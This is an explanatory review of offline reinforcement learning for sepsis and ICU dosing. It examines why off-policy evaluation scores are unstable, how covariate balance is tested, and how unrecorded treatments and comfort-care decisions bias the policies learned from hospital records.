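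## Sepsis policies scored again with different methods

The AI Clinician's high score came from one formula (weighted importance sampling) and one reward. The no-drug policy also scored well under that combination, and another formula or reward might give more sensible results. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried many combinations in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on the MIMIC-III sepsis records.

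### How the ranking changes with the method

Luo and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations but replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital and left out patients with gaps in their records. They trained four policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms and a fifth to imitate the doctors. They compared these with five simple policies that ignore the patient's condition. One gives no drugs, one always gives the highest doses, and one chooses between those two at random. The other two choose at random among all 25 combinations, one with equal probability and the other in proportion to how often doctors chose each combination overall.

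They also used three rewards. The first is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The second follows the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, and adds or subtracts 15 at the end. The third follows NEWS2, a risk score based on vital signs, and lies between −1 and 0 at each step. Higher values are better in every column below.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling, survival reward | Same formula, SOFA reward | Same formula, NEWS2 reward | Doubly robust estimate, survival reward |
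|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (recorded return) | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 | |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.95 |
| Highest doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 | −0.38 |
| No drugs or highest doses, at random | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.66 |
| Random, equal probability | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 | −0.58 |
| Random, at doctors' frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 | −0.49 |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 | −0.54 |
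| Deep Q-network | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 | −0.51 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 | −0.54 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.95 |

Under weighted importance sampling, choosing doses at random with the doctors' frequencies ranked first for two of the three rewards, and both this policy and the other random policy scored higher than the doctors for all three. With the survival reward, even the policy trained to imitate the doctors scored 25 points higher than they did. The deep Q-network ranked second, eighth and second of the ten policies under the three rewards. Always giving the highest doses ranked last under weighted importance sampling with the survival reward, but second under the doubly robust estimate.

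The doubly robust estimates also put every policy close to zero, on a scale from −100 to +100, although the doctors' patients had an average return of 61.54. Luo and colleagues found that the errors of the underlying value model clustered around 100, as they would if the model predicted roughly zero whether a patient lived or died. They concluded that errors in both the value model and the estimated behaviour policy had made the method unreliable.

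Some of the repeated numbers in the table suggest that very few patients determined the scores. As in the AI Clinician's test, a survivor with a full 18-step record has a return of 84.29, which is exactly the no-drug policy's score. A survivor with a 15-step record has a return of 86.87, which is exactly the score of random dosing at the doctors' frequencies. Three policies also have identical scores under each of the three rewards. The NEWS2 return adds up values from every step of a stay, so two patients would rarely have the same total. Most likely, a single survivor had nearly all the weight for all three policies.

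The scores in smaller groups were even less stable. In one of 12 subgroups, patients whose risk score fell quickly but with large swings, the doctors' average return was 78.97. A policy of random dosing with equal probability scored 88.59, and one of random dosing at the doctors' frequencies scored −94.02. Neither policy uses information about the patient, so a true difference of 183 points out of a possible 200 is not credible.

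Standard corrections did not resolve the issue. When Luo and colleagues averaged scores over many bootstrap samples, the score for random dosing at the doctors' frequencies fell from 86.87 to 54.60, below the doctors' score. When they capped the weights instead, it stayed at 86.87. They also recalibrated the estimated behaviour policy to better match how often doctors chose each treatment, but this moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some of the simple policies still beat the doctors under every reward.

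Luo and colleagues attribute the instability to the smallest behaviour probabilities, which produce the largest weights and had the largest model errors. The claim about weights is sound, but the claim about errors is partly true by definition. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded treatment, so a rare treatment always has a large error, even if the model estimates its probability correctly.

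They recommend including simple policies in every study as a check. If random dosing outscores experienced doctors, the scoring method is probably at fault. Passing this check doesn't show that a method is good, however. With the NEWS2 reward, for instance, the no-drug policy scored slightly below the doctors, as expected, but apparently because of the same single patient.

One result favoured reinforcement learning. In the subgroup with quickly falling risk, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 under the NEWS2 reward, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues see potential for individualized treatment in this result. But random dosing also scored higher than the doctors in that subgroup under the same formula, at −3.14, so by their own check the score is weak evidence.

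### Choosing among policies when their true value is known

Luo and colleagues could not tell which of their scores were right, but Tang and Wiens could because they used simulated patients. Each patient in their simulator has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and may have diabetes. The eight possible actions are combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients are discharged once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and they die if three or more vital signs are abnormal. The simulator's code contains the probability of every change in a patient's condition, so Tang and Wiens could calculate the exact value of any policy.

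The 96 candidate policies all came from fitted Q-iteration, with different network sizes, learning rates and numbers of training rounds. A researcher with only hospital records has to choose among such candidates by an estimated score. The score that takes the least computation is the value that the algorithm estimated while learning each policy. These values had a rank correlation of less than 0.3 with the true values, compared with 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation and 0.74 for weighted importance sampling.

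Because learning favours overestimated actions, a policy's estimated value can be high either because the policy is good or because the estimation errors were large. Tang and Wiens used fitted Q-evaluation to keep the policy fixed and estimate its value again from 10,000 other patients, whose chance outcomes were different.

This is a good reason to prefer fitted Q-evaluation for choosing a policy, but a method can rank policies well and still get their values wrong. Tang and Wiens also tried building a model of the patients from the data and running each policy in it, much as Komorowski and colleagues did in their reply to critics. This method scored nearly every policy close to zero, yet the rank correlation between its scores and the true values was 0.66. Only the order matters for choosing the best of 96 candidates, but researchers need an accurate value to claim that the chosen policy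 is better than the doctors.

Tang and Wiens also measured how much value was lost by choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of the truly best one. Choosing by weighted doubly robust estimation sometimes lost more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. However, the five highest-scoring candidates nearly always included one that was about as good as the best, whichever method produced the scores. Identifying it would require testing all five, which a researcher can do in a simulator but a hospital could do only by trying unproven policies on patients.

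Fitted Q-evaluation needs a separate series of regressions for each candidate, which takes much more computation than reweighting. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest first discarding the weakest candidates with weighted importance sampling. When they applied fitted Q-evaluation only to the top 24 of the 96 candidates, they lost no more value than when they applied it to all 96, and used a fraction of the computation.

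### Two methods that disagree about the same patients

In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) applied both of the better-ranked methods to hospital records. They used conservative Q-learning to find doses of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, that would prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. They trained the policy on 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul, divided into six-hour steps, and tested it on separate admissions there and on 274 admissions in Salzburg. The reward was +1 at the end of a stay without delirium and −1 when delirium occurred.

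| Records | Method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 |
| Seoul | Weighted importance sampling | −0.475 | 0.283 |
| Salzburg | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| Salzburg | Weighted importance sampling | 0.923 | −0.251 |

In the Seoul records, the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation but lower under weighted importance sampling. The weighted estimate depended on very little data, with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −3.197 to 1.222. In Salzburg, the effective sample size was 8 out of 274, and the interval's upper limit was 2.667, although a patient's return cannot exceed 1.

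The learned policy differed greatly from practice. Among Seoul patients who developed delirium, for example, it recommended about half the dose clinicians gave on average. If the share of usable data stayed the same, an effective sample of 100 patients would require about 76,000 admissions.

Two things favor fitted Q-evaluation over the weighted estimates: it had narrow confidence intervals, and it did best in the simulator of Tang and Wiens. The abstract of the dexmedetomidine paper reports only the fitted Q-evaluation results. The clinicians' own policy offers a check on them. The records already show what happened under that policy, so its value is the average recorded return. Weighted importance sampling should reproduce this average, because all the weights are close to 1 when a policy is compared with itself. Its estimates for the clinicians' policy were between 0.270 and 0.292 in all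 five Seoul test sets.

Fitted Q-evaluation's estimates of the same clinicians' value ranged from −0.570 in one test set to 0.436 in another. Its overall estimate for them was −0.051, which is 0.33 below the weighted estimate of 0.283. The learned policy's value was 0.390, so its reported advantage over the clinicians was 0.44. Using the weighted estimate for the clinicians instead reduces that advantage by three quarters, to about 0.11, which is smaller than the error in the fitted estimate for the clinicians. The confidence interval for that estimate, −0.077 to −0.025, is far from 0.283, so it apparently leaves out most of the error in the fitted model.

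Lee and colleagues wrote that their effective sample sizes were too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty, and called for larger retrospective evaluations before any prospective study. But they also listed the favourable weighted result from Salzburg among the study's strengths, though it depends on the equivalent of eight admissions.

### Testing whether the weights make patients comparable

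In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the treatment groups tend to be alike at the start. In hospital records, sicker patients usually get more treatment. Importance weights should correct for this, and researchers can partly test whether they do by comparing the recorded characteristics of the weighted groups. Groups with the same average blood pressure, age and so on have *covariate balance*. Medical statisticians check this routinely, but Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, note that researchers using offline reinforcement learning seldom do.

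Suppose 40 patients have a blood pressure of 60 mmHg and another 60 patients have 80 mmHg. Doctors give a vasopressor to 30 of the first group and 12 of the second. The treated patients then have an average pressure of 65.7 mmHg and the untreated ones 76.6 mmHg, so their outcomes are not comparable. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment he or she received. The 30 treated patients with low pressure get a weight of 1/0.75 and count as 40, while the 12 with higher pressure get 1/0.2 and count as 60. The weighted average pressure is then 72 mmHg for both treated and untreated patients, so the groups balance. If the behaviour model, which estimates the treatment probabilities, had ignored blood pressure and given everyone the same 42% chance of treatment, the difference of 11 mmHg would have remained after weighting and revealed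 the mistake.

For treatment over several steps, Spear and colleagues calculate the imbalance as follows.

1. Choose two sequences of treatments, such as no drugs for two steps and a moderate amount of fluid for two steps.
2. For every patient who received the first sequence, divide a measurement, such as blood pressure at the latest step, by the estimated probability of the whole sequence. Add up the results and divide by the total number of patients. Do the same for the second sequence.
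3. Take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign, and divide it by its estimated standard error.
4. Average the result over pairs of sequences, and repeat this for each measurement and each time step.

They used two criteria. The first, from earlier work on balance, requires the result to be below 0.25. The second requires the weighted groups to be more alike than the unweighted ones.

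The sepsis records, with the usual 25 actions and up to 18 steps, failed the first criterion. On the test patients, the weights improved balance for only the first two steps, or eight hours of treatment. When the actions were limited to fluids, which left five, the improvement lasted four steps. Shortening the stays sometimes extended the improvement by a step.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either the behaviour models in such studies are wrong or lack important variables, or the test fails over long stays. Both would look like poor balance, so they can't tell which is true. With 25 actions there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 390,625 after four, far more than there are patients. Each sequence soon has one patient or none, and that patient's weight may be enormous. Some of the calculated variances were too large for the computer to represent. When the researchers cut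 the training data to the size of the test data, balance was lost as early as in the test data. The number of patients can therefore change the result even when the behaviour model stays the same.

The usual ways of limiting large weights make the test falsely reassuring. With a cap, nearly every weight reaches the limit over a long stay, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. Weighted importance sampling instead divides each weight by the sum of the weights. When only one patient received a sequence, this divides the patient's weight by itself, and the result is 1 however wrong the weight was. With either method, the imbalance appeared to shrink as stays grew longer, because the weights had stopped having any effect.

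The 25% threshold is also unsuitable for this version of the test. Researchers originally used it for a difference divided by the ordinary spread between patients, which is much larger than the standard error. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not carry over. A difference divided by its standard error averages about 0.8 through chance alone, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. When one patient has nearly all the weight, the ratio is close to 1 whatever the patient's measurements are. Failing the first criterion is therefore weak evidence about the sepsis studies.

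A more serious problem is that treatment changes later measurements. If a vasopressor works, patients who received it at the first step should have higher blood pressure at the second than patients who did not. The test counts this difference as imbalance, although it would exist even with perfect weights and no hidden confounder. The paper's mathematical derivation wrongly assumes that earlier treatments do not affect the sequence of states. A fairer test would compare patients with the same treatment history just before each new decision.

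The sepsis result is therefore not good evidence that the weights are biased. It doesn't support the existing scores either, because no one has shown that the weights make patients comparable beyond the first few hours.

Even a perfect result would not rule out confounding by unrecorded factors, because the test can compare only what the records contain. In the earlier example, where nobody recorded that some patients looked gravely ill, the recorded measurements would balance perfectly, yet the low dose would still look better than it is. Although Spear and colleagues describe the test as able to detect hidden confounding, they also call balance necessary but not sufficient.

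### Running offline-trained policies on simulated patients

Researchers can avoid retrospective scoring by running the learned policy on simulated patients. EpiCare, a 2024 benchmark, moves simulated patients from one decision to the next in fixed steps until remission or the end of the episode. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer benchmark mentioned earlier, in which the patient's condition changes continuously and decisions can come at irregular times. It fits a separate model to each patient's MIMIC-III records, combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network.

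For the offline experiment, they first trained a policy for each simulated patient by letting it try treatments on that patient. They used these policies to generate a fixed dataset, trained new policies on that data alone, and then ran both kinds of policy on ten test patients. The table gives the average SOFA score after 96 hours; a higher score means more organ failure.

| Policy | Learned from the patient's own data | Learned from other patients' data |
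|---|---|---|
| Policy that generated the data | 5.16 | |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning | 5.82 | 7.06 |
| Deep Q-network | 7.81 | 9.34 |

All the offline policies did worse than the policy that produced their data. The deep Q-network, which has no safeguard against overestimating rare actions, did much worse even when it learned from the same patient it later treated. Guarded conservative Q-learning, which penalizes poorly documented states and actions, came close to the original policy. These results support the concern about untested actions and suggest that caution during learning helps.

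The comparison was hard for offline learning, though, because the original policy had practised on the same patient it treated, which left little to improve. Doctors cannot practise this way, and their records contain more mistakes that a new policy could correct, so an offline policy might do better against them.

Wang and colleagues also ran the benchmark on simulated patients with dangerously low blood pressure, where the methods ranked differently. Guarded conservative Q-learning, trained offline on each patient's own data, kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the policy trained by trial and error with the same fixed decision times. With ten patients and standard deviations of about 20 and 27 percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

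## Treatments that were given but not recorded

Most of the sepsis policies discussed so far are based on the assumption that patients received the recorded doses. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) presents another such policy, learned from MIMIC-III, and considers what happens when this assumption fails. If a treatment is missing from the records, the doctor appears to have given a lower dose than they did, which shifts the estimated value of each action.

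### A policy that accepts a range of doses

Liu and colleagues used 21,189 intensive-care stays, divided into 335,703 four-hour steps. They defined 30 actions by combining five levels of fluid with six levels of vasopressor, including none. They sorted patients' conditions into 200 states, based on measurements and on the fluids and vasopressors recorded over the previous 12 hours. The reward was +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

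When Liu and colleagues grouped patients by unweighted measurements, patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, often shared a state with less ill patients. The less ill patients received less treatment and survived more often, so a policy learned from such a state favours less treatment for everyone in it. Liu and colleagues reduced this bias by giving more weight to measurements that correlated with treatments and outcomes. In the new states, patients with and without shock received more similar vasopressor doses.

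Most sepsis policies recommend a single dose. To find a range of doses, Liu and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the patients and estimated the value of every action in each sample. They rejected actions whose values were significantly below that of the best action, accepted the others, and marked those that doctors had never taken in the patient's state. They rejected 69.9% of the doctors' recorded actions. When they added a reward for lowering the patient's predicted risk of death, the share rejected fell to 64.0%, and the average recommended fluid fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours.

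These percentages probably overstate how often the data contradict the doctors, because the test apparently treated the 100 bootstrap values for each action as separate observations. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 0.80 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the actions were equally good and the errors independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in three. Yet a test comparing the two sets of 100 bootstrap values would give a p-value of about 0.00003 and reject the second action, even after correction for 30 comparisons. Running more bootstrap samples would lower the p-value further, even though the patient data would be the same.

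The learned policy also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, but this was certain in advance because Liu and colleagues derived the learned policy by choosing the highest-valued actions in a model, then used the same model to estimate both values. In that model, a policy of giving the lowest level of fluid and no vasopressors scored about as well as the doctors' policy.

The researchers called "the inability to train and test in an online setting" the primary limitation of reinforcement learning in healthcare. Without online testing, they wrote, many errors caused by biased data or missing treatment records go undiscovered, and a policy's true performance is hard to evaluate. They did not claim to have shown that their own policy would help patients.

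### How a missing entry changes the estimates

Software that prepares hospital records has to replace blanks with numbers, usually zero for drugs. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, which predicts recovery in septic shock, uses such rules for MIMIC-IV. It counts an interval without a recorded vasopressor as a zero dose, ignores entries with unrecognised units, and treats an infusion with no recorded end time as lasting one minute. These rules are reasonable because most blanks mean that the patient received no drug, but they also make a dose that staff forgot to record look like a decision not to treat.

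Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state. Doctors give a drug to 500 of them, and 400 of those survive. Of the other 500, 300 survive, so the drug raises survival from 60% to 80%. Now suppose nobody records the drug for 200 of the treated patients, so they appear in the data as untreated.

| Records | Survival of patients recorded as treated | Survival of patients recorded as untreated | Apparent benefit |
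|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 20 points |
| 200 entries missing, 160 of these patients survived | 240 of 300 (80%) | 460 of 700 (65.7%) | 14.3 points |
| 200 entries missing, all of these patients survived | 200 of 300 (66.7%) | 500 of 700 (71.4%) | −4.8 points |
| 200 entries missing, 130 of these patients survived | 270 of 300 (90%) | 430 of 700 (61.4%) | 28.6 points |

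If the patients whose treatment went unrecorded did as well as other treated patients, the drug still looks useful, but less useful than it is. If they all survived, the drug looks harmful. A milder version of this error could occur if staff tend to forget to record brief treatments for patients who recover quickly. If staff forget mainly in emergencies, the patients with unrecorded treatment are likely to be sicker than average, and the drug looks better than it is.

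Even if every patient with an unrecorded treatment survived, about 167 of the 500 treatment entries would have to be missing to hide a 20-point benefit. Far fewer missing entries could hide a smaller benefit. If the true survival rates were 72% with the drug and 70% without it, failing to record the drug for 18 survivors, fewer than 4% of the treated patients, would make it look slightly harmful. This matters for a policy that chooses among 30 combinations of doses, because neighbouring doses may differ little in their effects.

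In Liu and colleagues' model, a missing entry can also affect later decisions. The state includes the previous 12 hours of treatment, so one unrecorded dose makes the recorded action wrong for one step and can make the recorded state wrong for the next three.

### Why the usual checks miss the gap

In the example where all the patients whose treatment was not recorded survived, the policy of never giving the drug scores 71.4%. The doctors score 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 patients survived, and missing drug entries do not change that. The policy therefore seems 1.4 percentage points better than the doctors, but it would lower survival by 10 percentage points.

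A random split leaves this error in both the training and held-out data, so held-out patients show the same wrong survival rates on average. Adding more patients only makes the wrong estimate more precise. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's benefit runs from about −11 to +2 points. With 100,000 patients and the same share of missing entries, it runs from −5.4 to −4.1. Neither interval includes the true benefit of 20 points. The bootstrap has the same weakness because it resamples the same patients with the same missing entries. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their uncertainty estimates could not detect biases in the training data.

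Giving the drug to new patients would expose the error, because about 80 in 100 would survive rather than the 67 predicted from the records. The program would also log the treatments it chose, so it would depend less on charting, provided that staff gave those treatments.

*Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) explains that even purely random recording errors cannot cancel out when the treatment is yes-or-no. A treated patient can only be misrecorded as untreated, and an untreated patient only as treated, so the size and direction of the error depend on the treatment itself. These errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike.

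Bian and colleagues measured how recording errors affect off-policy evaluation in three simulated environments, where they misrecorded between 5% and 30% of actions at random. They tested five standard methods, including importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. In two environments, all five gave biased estimates, and the bias grew with the error rate. In the third, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the results changed little as the error rate rose. Two of the methods can provide confidence intervals, but these very rarely contained the true value. With Bian and colleagues' proposed correction, 91% to 98% of the intervals contained it, close to the intended 95%.

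They then applied the correction to 500 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, where the only decision at each step was whether to give intravenous fluid. The values below are discounted sums of SOFA scores, so lower is better. Dividing them by ten gives a weighted average score.

| Policy | Standard doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Estimate corrected for misrecorded treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
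| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 (64.27 to 69.55) | 65.92 (64.30 to 67.53) |

The standard method found almost no difference between the policies, while the corrected one clearly favoured always giving fluid. The conclusion can therefore depend on how researchers handle recording errors. The corrected conclusion may still be wrong, since nobody knows which treatments these patients actually received. The correction assumes that recording errors are unrelated to the outcome, which is false in the example where only survivors' entries went missing. It also assumes that, given the patient's state and true treatment, the reward is unrelated to the next state. That is doubtful here, because SOFA is calculated from organ measurements of the kind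 that also describe the state.

### How often intensive-care records are wrong

The largest known gap in MIMIC-III is in fluids given before intensive care. *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU* (Shahn, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) notes that the database covers 2001 to 2012 but documents these fluids only from 2008. Even in the later years, 1,687 of 4,091 sepsis patients who came from the emergency department (41%) had zero litres on record. Shahn and colleagues excluded them because a zero probably meant nobody had recorded the fluid. The 1,639 patients they kept had received an average of 2.1 litres before intensive care.

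Some of the zeros may be correct. But a patient who received two litres of fluid in the emergency department and has a zero on record will look untreated at the start of the stay. If her doctors then give little more fluid and she recovers, the algorithm attributes her recovery to the small dose, although the first two litres may have caused it.

Single injections, or boluses, can also easily go unrecorded. In *Mind the Gap*, Raimann, König and colleagues (2024) asked nurses in a Frankfurt intensive-care unit to tick a list for every bolus they gave. The 939 completed lists contained 999 boluses of norepinephrine or epinephrine, two vasopressors. After adjusting for the number of patients, the unit's digital records contained only 12% as many. For the sedative midazolam, the figure was 92%.

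These figures compare lists from the winter of 2023–24 with digital records from 2019 to 2022, so they do not measure the share of particular injections that went unrecorded. The pandemic and differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. The unit's syringe pumps automatically recorded continuous infusions, which make up most of the dose. An 80 kg patient on 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute receives 1,920 micrograms in four hours, so a missing bolus of 20 micrograms changes the total by about 1%. Missing boluses matter more for a patient who received only boluses, because the record then shows no vasopressor at all.

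Staff have less time to chart during emergencies. Morris, Couperus and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of "Real-Time" Electronic Health Record Documentation*, studied 52 cardiac arrests in a cardiac intensive-care unit. Nurses who took part reported that 47 patients received epinephrine within five minutes, but the electronic record showed this for only 42. The nurses could see the record and correct what they thought was wrong, so the comparison depends on their memory. Automatic recording may not close this gap because, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, staff still have to enter data by hand in emergencies, even when pumps are linked to the electronic record. Missing entries may therefore be most common among the sickest patients, for whom a treatment policy matters most.

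Recorded dose times seem more accurate on ordinary wards. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, 128 of 143 observed doses (90%) began within 15 minutes of the documented time, although some errors reached 67 minutes. If doses are spread evenly over a four-hour step, a 15-minute delay in charting moves about 6% of them into the next step, and a 67-minute delay moves 28%. Data processing can add further timing errors.

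Complete records can also contain invented entries. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. One said that when she was busy and a critically ill patient seemed fine, she filled in the hourly chart based on other hours. Another described marking a blood transfusion as finished while it was still running. Twelve interviews cannot show how common such entries are.

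### Checking the records against other sources

Infusion pumps log when an infusion starts and at what rate, so their logs can reveal treatments missing from the chart. Ni, Lingren and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, compared pump logs and drug charts with doctors' orders in a neonatal intensive-care unit. Overall, about 3% of the entries in each source differed from the order, but for epinephrine, 12.0% of chart entries and 9.7% of pump entries did. Most of the discrepancies appeared only in the pump logs and few appeared in both sources, so checking the charts alone would have missed most of them.

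Not all of these were dosing errors, because Ni and colleagues also counted correct doses whose orders came more than 30 minutes late. In addition, 29% of the pump logs in 2014 and 34% in 2016 lacked a valid patient number or drug name. Pumps also do not log drugs that staff inject by hand.

Pharmacy records can show whether a ward used more of a drug than its charts account for. Raimann and colleagues found signs of such a gap in Frankfurt but could not measure it, partly because staff discard unfinished syringes. Supply totals also do not show which patient received the drug, so they cannot be used to correct an individual trajectory.

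Reading the whole chart can sometimes recover missing treatment information. In a case described in *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System*, a nurse changed an infusion rate 76 minutes before the matching order appeared in the system. Reviewers read the chart and confirmed that a doctor had given the order verbally and that the dose was correct. Chart review cannot recover a treatment that nobody wrote down.

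Comparing hospitals can reveal recording habits that look normal within any one of them. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions when they prepared the eRI database for their external test of the AI Clinician. They excluded the many hospitals that had no real-time pump rates. In England, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* found procedural or documentation deviations in 9.9% of infusions at one hospital trust and 100% at another, largely because the trusts had different rules. Fluid totals may not be comparable either. *Inconsistency in Fluid Balance Calculations in UK Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports that units differ in which fluids they count and often leave out the small volumes used to flush drugs through a line.

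If a drug's estimated benefit is much larger in hospitals with automatic pump records than in those with manual charting, missing entries could explain the gap. Differences between the patients could also explain it, so researchers would still need to check individual records.

Researchers don't have to check every record. In the example where all 200 patients with unrecorded treatment survived, they could draw a random 70 of the 700 patients recorded as untreated and look them up in reliable pump logs. On average, they would find 20 who had received the drug, all of whom survived, and 50 who had not, of whom 30 survived. Scaling these counts up to all 700 patients recovers the true survival rates of 80% with the drug and 60% without it. The 60% estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a sample of 70 could expose the problem, but measuring the drug's benefit precisely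 would take a much larger sample.

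## End-of-life care and other unrecorded reasons for treatment

Even a complete drug chart rarely records why a doctor chose a dose. Doctors may stop a vasopressor because the patient's blood pressure has recovered, or because the patient is dying and care has turned to comfort, which means relieving suffering rather than trying to prolong life. The chart can show the same falling dose in both cases. Because the reason is also linked to whether the patient survives, it is a hidden confounder if the program has no record of it.

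### Two wrong lessons from comfort care

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and a high level is a warning sign in sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have moderately raised lactate and another 100 have very high lactate. Patients in comfort care receive no vasopressor. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Lactate | Patients in full treatment | Their average dose | Patients in comfort care | Average dose for all 100 |
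|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately raised | 98 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.216 |
| Very high | 70 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.210 |

Doctors who were trying to save their patients gave 36% more vasopressor to the sicker group. But a model trained to imitate doctors, without a record of who received comfort care, predicts the average dose for all patients in each group, including those receiving comfort care, so it recommends slightly less for the sicker group.

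A program that learns from survival instead overestimates the benefit of treatment. Suppose 28 of the 70 fully treated patients with very high lactate survive, and all 30 patients in comfort care die. Vasopressors then seem to raise survival from 0% to 40%, even if those 30 patients would have died on any dose. This error may partly explain why the policies of Nanayakkara and colleagues recommended vasopressors for patients close to death far more often than doctors gave them.

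The size of the problem depends on the hospital. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review which found that the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

### An audit that raises lactate

Ren and Liao looked for the first of these mistakes in two models trained on MIMIC-III sepsis records. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and both use the previous 24 hours of measurements to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. The Medical Decision Transformer imitates doctors, and its inputs include the earlier doses. HCT-RL combines imitation with conservative Q-learning and does not receive the earlier doses.

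| Measure | Medical Decision Transformer | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation error (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (higher is better) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Change in treatment as lactate rises | about −15% | about +10% |

The Medical Decision Transformer did better on both standard measures, though by less than two points in fitted Q-evaluation. Its imitation error may be low because a model given the previous dose can do well by copying it, as Ren and Liao also point out.

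For the lactate audit, Ren and Liao replaced every lactate value in the test patients' records with the same number and left all other measurements unchanged. They did this for 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the average to five above it, and calculated the average amount of treatment each model recommended at each level. HCT-RL recommended more treatment at every higher level. The Medical Decision Transformer's recommendations fell to about 15% below their starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. Ren and Liao call this drop "toxic mimicry" and attribute it to patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment for comfort care.

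In another audit, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three got worse. The Medical Decision Transformer hardly distinguished the two situations, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended less vasopressor when all three got worse than when only blood pressure fell. This supports the concern about the model, but MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital, and Ren and Liao report no lactate audit on it.

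### Whether comfort care explains the result

The data had no label for comfort care, so Ren and Liao inferred the cause from the pattern. A direct test would be to identify these patients from doctors' notes, remove them and retrain the model. If the drop in treatment disappeared, the explanation would be much stronger.

This test would be useful because many of the clearest cases of withdrawal may have been missing from Ren and Liao's training data. Ren and Liao prepared their data in the same way as Komorowski and colleagues, whose code excludes probable comfort-care patients. If they kept this rule, they removed patients who, according to Ji and colleagues' description of the code, received vasopressors at some point, were off them when the data window ended, and died within 24 hours of that time.

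Fitted Q-evaluation also gives some reason to doubt that comfort care was the main cause. If many comfort-care patients remained in the data, death would usually follow withdrawal of treatment at high lactate, and the method should give a low value to a policy that copies it. Yet the Medical Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than HCT-RL. It may, however, have copied withdrawal too rarely to affect the average.

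The exclusion rule can distort the data because it depends on who died. Suppose doctors stop vasopressors in 100 patients before the window ends. Eighty recover, 15 die in comfort care, and 5 die within a day because their doctors stopped the drug too early. The rule removes all 20 deaths, so the survival rate after stopping appears to be 100%, when it was 94% among the 85 patients who were not in comfort care.

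The two models also differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to access to earlier doses. During imitation, HCT-RL gives 21 times as much weight to doses above a small threshold as to doses near zero, which makes it less likely to copy withdrawal. Ren and Liao did not test its components one at a time, and each lactate curve comes from a single training run. HCT-RL's importance weights can't identify comfort care either, because they reduce the influence of every common dose, whatever the doctor's reason for giving it.

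Changing lactate alone may also create patients unlike any in the records. Very high lactate usually comes with other abnormal results, but the audit left those at their recorded values and still gave the Medical Decision Transformer the real earlier doses. A patient with high lactate, normal blood pressure and falling doses may be recovering from shock, so less treatment could be right.

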